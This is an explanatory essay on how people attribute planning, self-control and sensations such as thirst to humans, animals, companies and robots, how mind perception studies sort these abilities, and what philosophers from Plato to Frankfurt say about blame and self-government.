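# Which mental abilities matter for autonomy and moral judgment: planning and self-control versus sensations such as thirst

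## What is being compared: planning, self-control and sensations such as thirst

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for people's judgments about which mental abilities another being has, whether or not those judgments are correct. People make these judgments about one another and about animals, companies and machines. They draw on them when deciding whom, if anyone, to blame for something that has gone wrong. In that decision, planning and self-control seem to matter more than the ability to feel thirst or pain, although feeling matters to some extent.

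Take one injury with four possible causes. On a hot afternoon a thirsty woman runs for a drinking fountain, knocks down an old man and breaks his wrist. Or a thirsty dog does it, on its way to a water bowl. Or a company, to save loading time, has its staff stack crates across the pavement, and the man trips over one. Or a delivery robot hits him while making for its charging point with a low battery. (The last case is not fanciful: the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists a news report from May 2026 about a man injured in a crash with such a robot.)

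The wrist is just as broken each time, but the agent differs, and some facts about the agent seem to bear on blame more than others. For the woman, these seem to include whether she saw him and whether she could have slowed down or waited a minute for her drink. Her thirst explains why she was running, and after a day without water it might even excuse her, but on an ordinary afternoon it has little bearing on whether she was at fault. The dog may be just as thirsty but is far less able to foresee a collision. The company cannot be thirsty, but it had a schedule and people who could have changed it.

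### Agency, experience and moral standing

Most research on these judgments uses two terms from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), in which Gray, Gray and Wegner found that people's ratings of minds fall into two groups. Agency is the perceived ability to plan, decide and control oneself. Experience is the perceived ability to have sensations and emotions, such as hunger, pain, fear or joy. Philosophers often use "agency" for any capacity to act, and in everyday speech "experience" can mean skill gained through practice. In mind perception research, both terms refer to the abilities an observer perceives in a being, which may differ from the abilities it has.

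Both groups also include more than the abilities in this section's title. Agency, as Gray and colleagues defined it, includes memory, communication and thought as well as planning and self-control. Experience includes emotions such as pride and embarrassment as well as sensations, which are felt bodily states such as thirst or pain. The difference between emotions and sensations matters for blame, because someone may think that a being must be capable of guilt to deserve blame but see no reason why it must also be capable of thirst.

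A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who can be held responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. Gray and colleagues trace this distinction back to Aristotle and link agency to moral agents and experience to moral patients. The woman at the fountain is both. Most people would call the dog a patient, since kicking it would wrong it, but would hesitate to call it an agent. A company is arguably an agent but not a patient, and people disagree about how to classify the robot.

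### Blame and its neighbours

Blame means holding an agent at fault for a bad act or outcome. People also say "to blame" when they mean only causal responsibility, as when a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour or a cat for a broken vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets this use aside. The robot is causally responsible for hitting the man, whatever its mind is like. If the old man forgives the woman, he stops blaming her but still believes that she caused his fall.

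Wrongness is harder to keep separate. According to *Moral Judgments*, Malle's (2021) review of the psychology, people call an act morally wrong when they think someone intentionally broke a moral norm. Blame also covers accidents. If the woman never saw the man, we can naturally ask how much blame she deserves for his fall, but it would be odd to ask how wrong the fall was.

According to Malle, when a harm was intentional, people ask what the agent's reasons were and whether they justify the act. When it was unintentional, people ask whether the agent could have prevented it and whether the agent was obliged to. Whether the agent could have prevented it depends on mental factors, such as whether this agent could foresee the outcome, and physical ones, such as whether there was time to stop. Planning and self-control clearly matter here, since an agent that cannot look ahead or check itself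 could not have prevented much. Thirst has no obvious role except as a reason for acting or as a pressure that made restraint harder.

Punishing someone is different from blaming them. One can blame a friend without wanting her punished, or scold a dog to train it without thinking it at fault. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, list moral sanctions and moral judgments as separate phenomena, but some researchers average answers to questions about blame and punishment into a single score. The survey behind the terms agency and experience asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, so its results strictly concern punishment rather than blame.

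Legal liability can differ from all of these. A court may order a dog's owner or a robot's operator to pay for the injured wrist even if nobody did anything blameworthy. Legal categories aren't a reliable guide to moral standing either. Axios reports in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* that Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians. This classification determines where the robots may drive, but not whether they are moral agents.

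Malle lists several meanings of "responsibility", including causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions and deserving blame, and notes that recent moral psychology has largely dropped it as a measure. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment weigh what the agent had in mind and how things turned out differently. A finding about one judgment therefore does not automatically apply to another. Careful wording does not fully solve this problem because, as Malle points out, participants asked to rate how "wrong" an accident was may answer a question about blame instead.

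Questionnaires mostly record whether people judge someone blameworthy, and some philosophers would add that a rating scale never measures blame itself. On their view, blaming someone also takes something like resentment or protest. A criminal, for example, can recognise that his partner's deed was blameworthy but admire him for it rather than blame him.

### Planning, self-control and two meanings of autonomy

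Planning means holding a goal, putting the steps towards it in order, and revising them when circumstances change. A delivery robot does all of this in a modest way when it works out a route to a customer's door and finds another because roadworks block the pavement. A dog that runs straight at a bowl has a goal, but the run alone is not evidence that the dog put steps in order.

Self-control is the ability to hold back an impulse that conflicts with a goal or rule one accepts. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, the philosopher Mohan Matthen gives the example of being hungry at one o'clock but putting off eating because he is due at a doctoral examination. His hunger still gives him a reason to eat, but he has a better reason to wait. Matthen adds that competing reasons normally win "without undue effort", so self-control need not involve a visible struggle. It does require a conflict,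 so a robot whose motor cannot exceed walking pace shows no self-control by keeping to that pace.

The two sides of the comparison are connected because, in people and animals, bodily states such as hunger and thirst supply many of the impulses that self-control holds back. The woman's thirst and her ability to wait belong to the same episode, and asking which matters more for blame means considering the impulse and the restraint separately.

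People often describe a being that plans and restrains itself as autonomous, but the word has two meanings. In philosophy, autonomy is self-government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulation. In engineering, it means operating without supervision. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots* defines a delivery robot as a cargo device whose driving technology can operate "with or without human supervision", and this definition doesn't require the device to have reasons. A robot that follows a fixed route all day with nobody watching can therefore be autonomous in the engineering sense without governing itself, while a clerk can act on her own reasons even if her manager watches her every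 move.

Philosophers disagree about what self-government requires, and it may not be enough to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so she could act wrongly without being to blame.

### Taking thirst apart

The word "thirst" covers a bodily deficit, a felt sensation and an urge to drink. In *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, Szczepanska-Sadowska (2025) gives the usual description of thirst as an unpleasant sensation that provokes drinking, but also uses the word for the need for water itself. This need arises as the body loses water and the dissolved particles in the blood become more concentrated. A healthy body keeps that concentration within a range of 1–2%.

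A water deficit, the sensation of thirst and the urge to drink usually occur close together, but they can occur separately. According to the nutrition review *Fluid and water balance*, thirst begins after a loss of 1–2% of body water, so people don't feel a smaller deficit. *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* points out that some of the body's responses to a deficit, such as excreting less water, never become conscious. A drink quenches thirst within minutes, before the gut has absorbed it, so the feeling stops while the deficit remains. People with adipsia, a disorder of the thirst system, may feel no thirst even when the sodium in their blood is far too high.

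How much people drink can also differ from how much water they need and how thirsty they feel. Banasikowski and Hawken (2019), in *The Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis, Homeostatic Satiety, and Compulsions*, describe psychiatric patients who drink dangerous amounts of water with no physiological cause. Some report great thirst, but more say they drink to feel better, to purify themselves or to quiet an obsession. Most everyday drinking also happens out of habit, with meals or in company. Old age is a less certain example. Many physiologists hold that older people feel less thirst, but *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality* traces much of that belief to hospital patients. In carefully controlled conditions, older people's sense of thirst appeared unchanged, yet they drank less after dehydration.

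Philosophers disagree about whether the sensation and the urge are separate. Matthen argues that hunger is a felt desire to eat, with no separate stomach unease that eating is meant to relieve, and he extends much of this account to thirst. *The mind of the hungry agent* (2020) treats hunger as a compound of bodily feeling, unpleasantness and a shift in attention. In *What the Body Commands*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Colin Klein treats thirst as a command from the body to drink and holds that such commands need not feel bad. On Matthen's view, a creature without the feeling could not have human thirst, though it could still have something else that drives it to drink.

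Machines make that possibility concrete. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, note that the word "hunger" runs together a body, a need, a sensation and an emotion, and that these may not coincide in an AI as they do in animals. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, built a simulated robot with a variable called Thirst. Its value starts at 0.5, which is also its set point (the level the program tries to maintain), and decays with each time step since the last drink. The strength of the motivation to drink is a subtraction:

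motivation = set point − current level

After ten steps without a drink, the level has dropped to about 0.18, so the motivation is about 0.32. The program makes the same calculation for hunger and curiosity, and the robot expresses the need with the largest result. It then babbles a sound and learns by trial and error which sound leads a person to hand over the drink.

That number is a fair counterpart of the urge, because it grows with the shortfall and steers what the robot does next. It is a weaker counterpart of the bodily deficit, since a simulated robot loses no water and would not break down at zero. A delivery robot's battery is a better match, because the robot stops when the charge is gone. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes similar designs, in which a machine's reward depends on internal states such as its energy. None of this arithmetic requires the shortfall to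 feel like anything. Philosophers call such feeling phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state. A subtraction does very little of what thirst does, so it could lack feeling even if any state that did everything thirst does would be felt. The human body also regulates much of its water without any feeling.

### Three separate questions

When given the wrong object, the simulated robot also looks down, lowers its antennae and makes a sad beep. A person watching may well attribute disappointment to it. Surveys and experiments on observers can show what people attribute to an agent, but finding out what the agent can do requires tests of the agent itself. Passers-by may credit a delivery robot with clever planning when a remote worker is steering it, or assume that a robot capable of planning cannot plan at all.

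A third question is what would justify blaming the agent, and a survey of people's opinions cannot settle it. Malle (2014) stresses that blame needs warrant, meaning that anyone who blames can be asked for their reasons. If the old man blames the robot, an engineer can check whether its sensors detected him in time and whether its program could have stopped it. If not, the robot could not have prevented the collision, and his complaint should be against whoever built it or sent it out. If so, he still has to argue that being able to stop is enough for blame, and that the robot need not also understand why it should stop.

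## Rating studies: how people sort mental abilities

Most of the evidence that people separate planning from sensation comes from questionnaires. In the best-known survey, the source of the terms agency and experience, Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed questionnaires from a public website. The groups of abilities came from factor analysis, not from respondents sorting them. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that puts together items whose ratings rise and fall together, so what the groups mean depends a good deal on what went into the calculation.

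### From pairs of characters to two factors

The survey had 13 characters: a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot named Kismet, and the respondent. Each respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one ability. Someone who had picked the hunger survey, for example, might see the girl beside the robot and mark on a five-point scale which was more capable of feeling hungry. Other respondents did the same for other abilities, such as planning or self-control. The 18 abilities covered did not include thirst, so hunger has to stand in for it.

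In *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) explain how they got from these comparisons to two groups. Each character appeared in 12 of the 78 pairs. For each ability, they first averaged a character's ratings over those 12 pairs and across everyone who took that survey. The averages formed a table with 13 rows, one per character, and 18 columns, one per ability.

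Next they correlated the columns. Two abilities correlate strongly if characters that score high on one also score high on the other. Hunger correlated strongly with fear, for example, but much less with self-control.

They then extracted factors from the correlations. A factor is a weighted sum of the abilities. The first factor uses whatever weights account for the most variation among the characters, and the next one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. A number called an eigenvalue gives the size of each factor. Every ability contributes one unit of variation, so 18 abilities make 18 units, and the share of each factor is a simple division:

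15.85 ÷ 18 = 0.88, or 88%

1.46 ÷ 18 = 0.08, or 8%

Gray and colleagues kept these two factors because only they had an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that each accounted for more variation than a single ability would.

The last step was rotation. The two factors are the axes of a flat map on which each ability is a point, and the axes can be turned without moving the points. Gray and colleagues used a method called varimax, which turns the axes so that, as far as possible, each ability lies close to one axis and far from the other. An ability's position along an axis is its loading, which measures how strongly it belongs to that factor.

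After rotation, 11 abilities loaded more heavily on the factor that Gray and colleagues named experience. They were, from highest loading to lowest, hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other seven loaded more heavily on agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Hunger has a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control has a loading of 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. Other abilities are harder to place. Pride and consciousness both count as experience, but only narrowly, with loadings of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Even planning, with a loading of 0.82 on agency, has a loading of 0.55 on experience.

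### Deserving punishment and being painful to harm

In six more surveys, people compared the same pairs of characters but gave personal judgments. Across the 13 characters, judgments of who would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Judgments of which character would be more painful to harm correlated 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. The other four judgments (whom people liked, would save from destruction, would make happy, and thought likely to have a soul) correlated with both, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.72.

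People usually cite these figures for the link between agency and moral responsibility. They are suggestive, but 13 characters is a small sample. By the usual formula, the correlation of 0.22 between perceived experience and punishment has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the survey leaves open whether perceived experience has some bearing on punishment. It does give a reason to think agency has more, because its correlation with punishment was 0.82, and the difference between the two correlations was statistically significant.

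There is also a problem with reading the 0.82 as a result about planning or self-control. The agency factor includes morality, which the survey defined as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, and morality has a loading of 0.93. Respondents may have wanted to punish the adults more than the dog because adults know that killing is wrong. The characters that people credited with moral knowledge were largely the ones they credited with self-control, and a correlation over 13 averages cannot pull these apart. (Nor can it show that seeing self-control in someone causes people to blame them, which takes an experiment.)

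### One scale of mind or two

The two eigenvalues, 15.85 and 1.46, describe the factors before rotation, and they are so unequal that one might question whether the survey found two dimensions. Rotation changes how the factors divide the variation they explain, but not the total or how well they fit the data. After rotation, the division is nearly even. The squares of the published loadings sum to 8.7 for experience and 8.6 for agency, or about 48% of the variation each.

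Turning the axes back by 45 degrees recovers the unrotated factors, and the result looks quite different from agency and experience:

| Ability | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Pain | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Pride | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Planning | 0.97 | −0.19 |
| Self-control | 0.81 | −0.56 |

On this reading, people judge minds mainly on one scale, from no mind to a full adult mind, and every ability rises along it. A second, much smaller dimension contrasts hunger with self-control, and planning contributes little to it. The loadings imply that, across the characters, planning correlates with hunger at about 0.66, compared with 0.32 for self-control and hunger.

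The choice of characters makes a large general factor likely. Most people would say that an adult woman can do everything on the list and that a dead woman can do little or none of it, and contrasts like this make the ratings of all 18 abilities rise and fall together. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, also object that guidelines for factor analysis recommend far more observations than variables, while this table had 13 characters and 18 abilities. They would not expect such an analysis to yield much more than one dimension.

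Tzelios, Williams and colleagues defend the single scale with better data in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022). In four studies, Australian psychology students rated at least 40 beings and things, including a rock, a chair, bacteria, Google, a gorilla and a human adult. Each student rated all of them on every ability, so the result could not come from averaging the answers of people who had rated different things. The team applied nine methods for counting dimensions to 500 random resamplings of each dataset. All nine methods favoured one dimension in two of the studies, and eight did in the other two. A single component accounted for 80–85% of the variance.

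That is strong evidence that a single score captures much of how people rank a rock, a gorilla and an adult, but weaker evidence that people draw no distinctions among abilities, because the four studies used only 11 abilities between them and as few as six at a time. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might change the structure. A wide range of beings also inflates the general factor. When Weisman and colleagues had people rate only a beetle or a robot, the largest unrotated factor explained 46% of the variance, compared with 63% when they used 21 beings from a stapler to an adult.

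A single scale from less mind to more does not easily explain the two moral judgments, though. In the 2007 survey, the characters that people thought most deserved punishment were not the ones they would find most painful to harm, whereas a single scale predicts that they would be the same. The contrast between hunger and self-control accounts for only 8% of the total variation, but judgments about punishment and harm differ along it, so it matters more for blame than that figure suggests.

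### Rating one being at a time

Another objection to the 2007 survey is that answers to its question don't show which abilities people think belong together. If one group of people ranks the characters by joy and another ranks them by pain, similar rankings show only that the characters line up in a similar order. Body weight and lifespan also tend to rise together among mammals, from mice to elephants, but nobody would conclude that they are the same property.

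Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, therefore reversed the design. They asked each person to rate one being on 40 mental abilities, using a scale from 0 to 6. People disagree about what a beetle can do, and their disagreements can show which abilities they connect. If those who think a beetle can feel pain also tend to think it can feel hunger, but are no more likely than anyone else to think it can remember, then people apparently connect pain with hunger and treat memory as separate.

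In their first study 405 American adults rated either a beetle or a robot, and a further 406 did so in an exact repeat. In the third study 400 people rated the two side by side. The fourth used 21 beings and objects, with 431 people rating one each. All four analyses produced the same three groups, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind:

- Body takes in hunger, pain, tiredness, fear and pleasure.
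- Heart takes in pride, guilt and embarrassment, along with telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint.
- Mind takes in seeing, hearing, remembering, communicating, making choices and working toward a goal.

Agency and experience each split across more than one group. Sensations, social emotions and perceptions, all forms of experience in a broad sense, fell into three different groups. Planning and self-control, both forms of agency, also fell into different groups. In the first study, self-restraint loaded more on heart (0.57) than on mind (0.30), whereas working toward a goal loaded more on mind (0.62) than on heart (0.17).

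Free will grouped with hunger and pain in all four studies, with a loading of 0.71 on the body factor in the first. This is surprising if free will means rational self-government, which would seem to belong near self-restraint. Weisman and colleagues suspect that in everyday speech the phrase can mean starting to move without outside causes, as a beetle does but a stapler doesn't. The phrase could therefore mislead researchers studying autonomy, since a respondent who denies that a machine has "free will" may mean that it is not alive.

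The choice of a beetle and a robot also shaped the result. Because the analysis pooled ratings of the two, any ability that separates an animal from a machine will tend to help form a factor. Doing computations had a loading of −0.73 on body in the first study, which seems to reflect the difference between robots and beetles more than a belief about bodies. Weisman and colleagues had originally registered a plan to analyse the two separately, but rejected it as flawed because it would miss differences between the beings. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable finding was a split between emotions and perceptions. The fourth study is somewhat reassuring because the three groups reappeared with 21 beings.

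Was it the design that made the difference, or just the longer list of abilities? Weisman and colleagues ran two further surveys to find out. In one, 248 people repeated the 2007 procedure with the original 18 abilities, and agency and experience came back. In the other, 549 people used the same procedure with all 40 abilities, and something close to agency and experience came back again. So the longer list alone does not produce body, heart and mind. Their conclusion was that people have one way of comparing beings and another way of thinking about how abilities hang together. (Tzelios and colleagues also varied whether students worked through the ratings being by being or ability by ability, and found one dimension either way, but a handful of abilities gives three groups little chance to appear.)

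The repeat of the original survey used the same 13 characters, so it did not test whether other characters would change the results. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from experience to agency, which showed that their placements were unstable. Pride loaded 0.76 on agency and 0.52 on experience in the repeat. Hunger, pain, planning and self-control did not move.

### How agency splits in two

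Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, addressed a different weakness in the 2007 list, which had no items for perception and only one each for some other kinds of ability. He left out vague words such as "personality", split "thinking" into believing, knowing, deliberating and reasoning, and added thirst and sleep alongside hunger and pain. In his first study, 160 American undergraduates each rated one of 16 agents on 28 abilities, and he analysed the answers of 148. The agents included a rabbit, a robot, a city council and a large company.

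Malle also used a stricter method, parallel analysis, to count factors. Gray and colleagues kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, a rule that finds too many factors when the list of items is long, because even unrelated ratings correlate a little by chance. In parallel analysis, a researcher shuffles the answers within each column hundreds of times, which destroys any real connection between abilities, and calculates the eigenvalues of the shuffled data. The researcher then keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are at least as large as their shuffled counterparts. In Malle's first study, the older rule gave four factors, the fourth with an eigenvalue of 1.04, and parallel analysis gave three. In a later study, the older rule and a related one gave six to 13 factors, while parallel analysis gave three or four.

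Only the general factor in the 2007 survey would pass this test. A table with 13 rows can yield at most 12 factors, and if these share 18 units of variation, they average 1.5 each. The second-largest factor in shuffled data would therefore almost always exceed the survey's second factor, which was 1.46. But the test is harsh here, because the survey's first factor, at 15.85, leaves only 2.15 units for all the others. The better reason to believe in the second factor is that it appeared again with new respondents.

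Malle's three groups were Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Affect is close to the earlier experience factor and covers bodily states and emotions. His examples are hunger, pain, taste, anger and joy. He doesn't single out thirst in his discussion, but he describes the group as covering physiology in general.

The abilities in the old agency factor were split between the other two groups. Morality, empathy and planning fell under Moral and Mental Regulation, together with values, obligations, deliberating, choosing, pride and shame. Remembering and communicating fell under Reality Interaction, together with perceiving and knowing. Malle describes Moral and Mental Regulation as a sequence in which an agent believes something, deliberates, chooses and plans, guided by its values and by the praise or blame it expects. Reality Interaction runs from perceiving something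 to knowing it, remembering it and telling someone about it.

The delivery robot from the first section shows why this matters for blame. People who watch it cross a road would credit it with detecting obstacles and reporting its position. In the 2007 scheme, communication and memory would raise its agency score, but in Malle's scheme they would raise only its Reality Interaction score. A high Reality Interaction score doesn't show whether people think the robot weighs what it ought to do, which seems much closer to what they want to know when they ask whether an agent is at fault.

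People who see more Moral and Mental Regulation also tend to see more Reality Interaction. When Malle let the groups correlate instead of forcing them to be independent, the correlation between these two was 0.42 in the first study and 0.30 in the second.

In the second study, 415 online participants each rated an average adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 abilities. The same three groups of abilities emerged, as they did in the fourth study, where 304 people judged an adult, a two-year-old or one of two kinds of robot. Results were less tidy when Malle asked which abilities people would *want* a robot to have. Two studies of about 100 people each mostly supported three groups, but in the fourth study, where 159 people answered that question, only a five-group solution made sense. Negative feelings such as stress separated from positive and social ones such as gratitude,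 and moral abilities separated from social understanding.

A study published the year before the two-factor paper had already divided agency. Malle reports that Kozak, Marsh and Wegner (2006) analysed ten items and found three groups: emotion, intention and cognition. Intention consisted of planning, having goals and doing things on purpose. Cognition included memory, thought and consciousness, and emotion included pain and pleasure. Wegner also co-wrote the two-factor paper.

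Malle agrees with Weisman and colleagues that memory and communication belong in a different group from morality and empathy, but they disagree about planning. Some of this disagreement probably comes from phrasing. The 2007 survey defined planning as making plans *and* working toward a goal, and later researchers used different halves of that definition. Weisman and colleagues asked about working toward a goal, which even a beetle heading for food might seem to do. Malle asked about planning in his first study and setting goals in his second, and it is easier to deny that a beetle does either. Malle also objects to the names "body" and "heart", because the body group includes basic emotions such as fear and the heart group includes moral abilities and restraint. He considers the heart group roughly the same as his Moral and Mental Regulation.

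### Other countries and newer surveys

Most of these respondents were American, and many of the others were students. In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 Japanese adults aged 17 to 75 to rate a friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god on the 18 abilities. Two factors had eigenvalues above 1, at 11.4 and 2.2. Takahashi and colleagues call them experience and agency, but all 18 abilities load on the larger one at 0.62 or more, so it looks like the general factor again. The smaller factor contrasts planning (0.59), memory (0.47) and self-control (0.40) with pain (−0.52) and hunger (−0.57).

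In that sample, the robot and the supercomputer scored higher on agency than the adult friend. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute stronger agency to artificial things than Westerners do. The scoring method could also explain the result. If the agency score is a contrast, in which sensations count against agency, a supercomputer gains points for having no hunger as well as for seeming able to plan, and a human friend loses points for being able to feel pain.

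Tzelios and colleagues describe later work with 23 abilities in which the three groups of body, heart and mind held up in American samples but less well in other countries. They also mention a study by Callahan and colleagues, who asked about 40 abilities in 36 kinds of animal and found two groups, one of emotional traits such as guilt and shame and one of cognitive traits such as intelligence.

People's backgrounds seem to affect how much mind they see in a particular being. In the 2007 sample, more religious respondents saw more agency in God and less in the dog, the chimpanzee, the girl and the woman. Gray and colleagues made 234 comparisons of this kind and found 23 statistically significant differences. Chance would produce about 12, so some of these differences are probably noise.

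Newer samples still produce two groups of abilities. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023) reports two factors among 181 participants, using several criteria for how many to keep. In China, Zhou, Bai and colleagues studied which mental abilities people think humans share with generative AI (*Unity without uniformity*, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, 2025). Their analysis of 28 abilities, including new ones such as creativity, sense of humour and aesthetic appreciation, produced an experience factor and an agency factor. Hunger (0.87) and pain (0.90) loaded strongly on experience, and planning (0.82) loaded strongly on agency. Self-control had one of the lowest loadings on agency (0.48), although it had the highest in 2007. Pride again loaded about equally on both factors (0.50 and 0.49).

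In later experiments in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues found that people reminded of generative AI put more emphasis on the abilities that set humans apart from it. How important someone thinks an ability is may therefore depend partly on whether they have just been thinking about AI, which complicates using such scales to study machines.

When people rate a single robot, moral abilities can separate from the rest of agency. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated a robot on all the 2007 abilities except pain. The first experiment produced three factors: experience, agency, and one for understanding emotions and morality. The analysis produced two factors only when the researchers fixed the number at two. The three-factor result differs from the 2007 result, in which morality was among the strongest parts of agency, and it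 fits Malle's view that moral abilities form their own group.

Researchers who study AI have not settled on how many dimensions to use. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) presents Malle's three groups alongside agency and experience. *Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the number of dimensions "genuinely unsettled" and adopts four as a useful basis for engineering, without claiming that people's minds are organised that way.

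### Which placements are stable

The disagreement over numbers is easier to live with if one follows individual abilities from study to study:

| Study | Planning | Self-control | Hunger or thirst | Pain | Pride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, 13 characters | Agency | Agency | Experience (hunger) | Experience | Nearly equal on both |
| Weisman and colleagues, repeat of that survey | Agency | Agency | Experience (hunger) | Experience | Agency, with some experience |
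| Weisman and colleagues, four main studies | Mind (working toward a goal) | Heart (self-restraint) | Body (hunger) | Body | Heart |
| Malle | Moral and Mental Regulation | Moral and Mental Regulation (cognitive control in general) | Affect (hunger) | Affect | Moral and Mental Regulation |
| Takahashi and colleagues, contrast factor | Planning end | Planning end | Opposite end (hunger) | Opposite end | Near the middle |
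| Zhou and colleagues | Agency | Agency, weakly | Experience (hunger) | Experience | Nearly equal on both |

Hunger and pain always fall in the same group, which never includes planning or self-control. This holds whether people compare many beings or rate just one, in American, Japanese and Chinese samples, and with lists of 18 to 40 abilities. It is the best-supported part of the division. Thirst very probably belongs in the same group, since it is a felt bodily need like hunger, but there is little direct evidence because almost nobody has asked about it.

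Although people separate the two sides, their ratings of planning and hunger rise together across a wide range of beings, which is why a single scale fits so well. People still seem to recognise that a being can have one without the other, such as a frog that feels hunger but plans nothing, or a robot that plans its route but feels no hunger.

Planning and self-control are less closely linked. Ratings of the two go together when people compare many beings, but Weisman and colleagues found that when people judged a single being, self-restraint grouped with morality, and goal pursuit with perception and memory. An average "agency" score can hide this difference. Two machines could get the same score, one because people think it remembers and communicates well, and the other because they think it can restrain itself and tell right from wrong. It would be surprising if people blamed both equally.

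Of the five, pride is the least consistently grouped, and the other social emotions are not much more consistent. In Malle's second study, compassion and gratitude were grouped with pain and hunger, but when he asked which abilities people want robots to have, positive social emotions shifted towards the moral abilities. In the main studies by Weisman and colleagues, guilt was consistently grouped with self-restraint and telling right from wrong, even though guilt is a feeling. So someone can say that a machine must be capable of guilt before anyone can blame it without saying that it must also be capable of hunger or thirst.

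## Philosophical arguments: what an agent needs to be autonomous and answerable

Philosophers have long argued about which abilities an agent must have before anyone can justly blame it, and one of their oldest arguments is about thirst.

### Plato's thirsty man

In book IV of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the soul has more than one part. He starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while waving his arms does not violate this principle, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving, and a spinning top does not violate it either, because it is still along its axis while its rim goes round. Socrates then counts wanting a thing and refusing it as opposites. He also insists that thirst by itself is a desire for drink, not for anything more specific,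 such as *good* drink.

The argument depends on that last point. If thirst aimed at good drink, a thirsty man who declined foul water could be acting on his thirst alone. Since thirst aims only at drink, his refusal has to come from something else in him. Socrates observes that many people are thirsty and still refuse to drink. In Paul Shorey's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), thirst drives the soul "like a beast" and something different masters it. According to Socrates, reasoning holds these people back, and he infers that the soul has one part that calculates and another that hungers and thirsts.

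One can resist the inference. The man may want the water because his mouth is dry and refuse it because someone has poisoned it. He then wants it in one respect and refuses it in another, which the principle allows even in an undivided soul. Another objection is that the same reasoning would split the appetitive part in two, since a man who is thirsty but too comfortable in bed to fetch water has two conflicting appetites. Shorey's notes mention Descartes, who held that the soul is single and that its supposed lower part is really the body, and Leslie Stephen, who denied that reason is a faculty separate from the emotions.

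Shorey thinks the practical point holds whatever one thinks of the theory that the soul is divided, and he seems right. His examples are King David, who refused water that his soldiers had risked their lives to fetch, and Philip Sidney, who passed his cup to a wounded comrade. Both men were thirsty, but their thirst did not determine what they did. The later arguments require only that people can act this way, which is a much weaker claim than that the soul is divided.

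In the *Republic*, some feelings help a person to govern himself, though thirst is not among them, so Plato's line does not fall between thought and feeling. Socrates tells of Leontius, who noticed some corpses by the place of execution and felt both a longing to look and a revulsion against it. Leontius covered his head for a while, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and cursed his own eyes. Socrates takes anger of this kind to be a third part of the soul, one that normally supports reason against appetite.

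### Three accounts of governing oneself

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, replaces parts of the soul with levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as drink. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves him to act, or would move him. A second-order desire is a desire to have or to lack some desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. A second-order desire need not be a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug, so as to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take any.

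Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. On this account, skilled planning is not enough for self-government.

Frankfurt's hard case is the unwilling addict, who hates his craving and always fights it, but always loses. A wanton addict may feel the same two desires, for the drug and against it, but doesn't care which one wins. Frankfurt holds that the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. A willing addict couldn't resist either, but he is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada 2017) points out that both addicts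 lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express their selves. If Frankfurt is right about the pair, responsibility depends on whether an action expresses the agent's self, not on whether the agent can control it.

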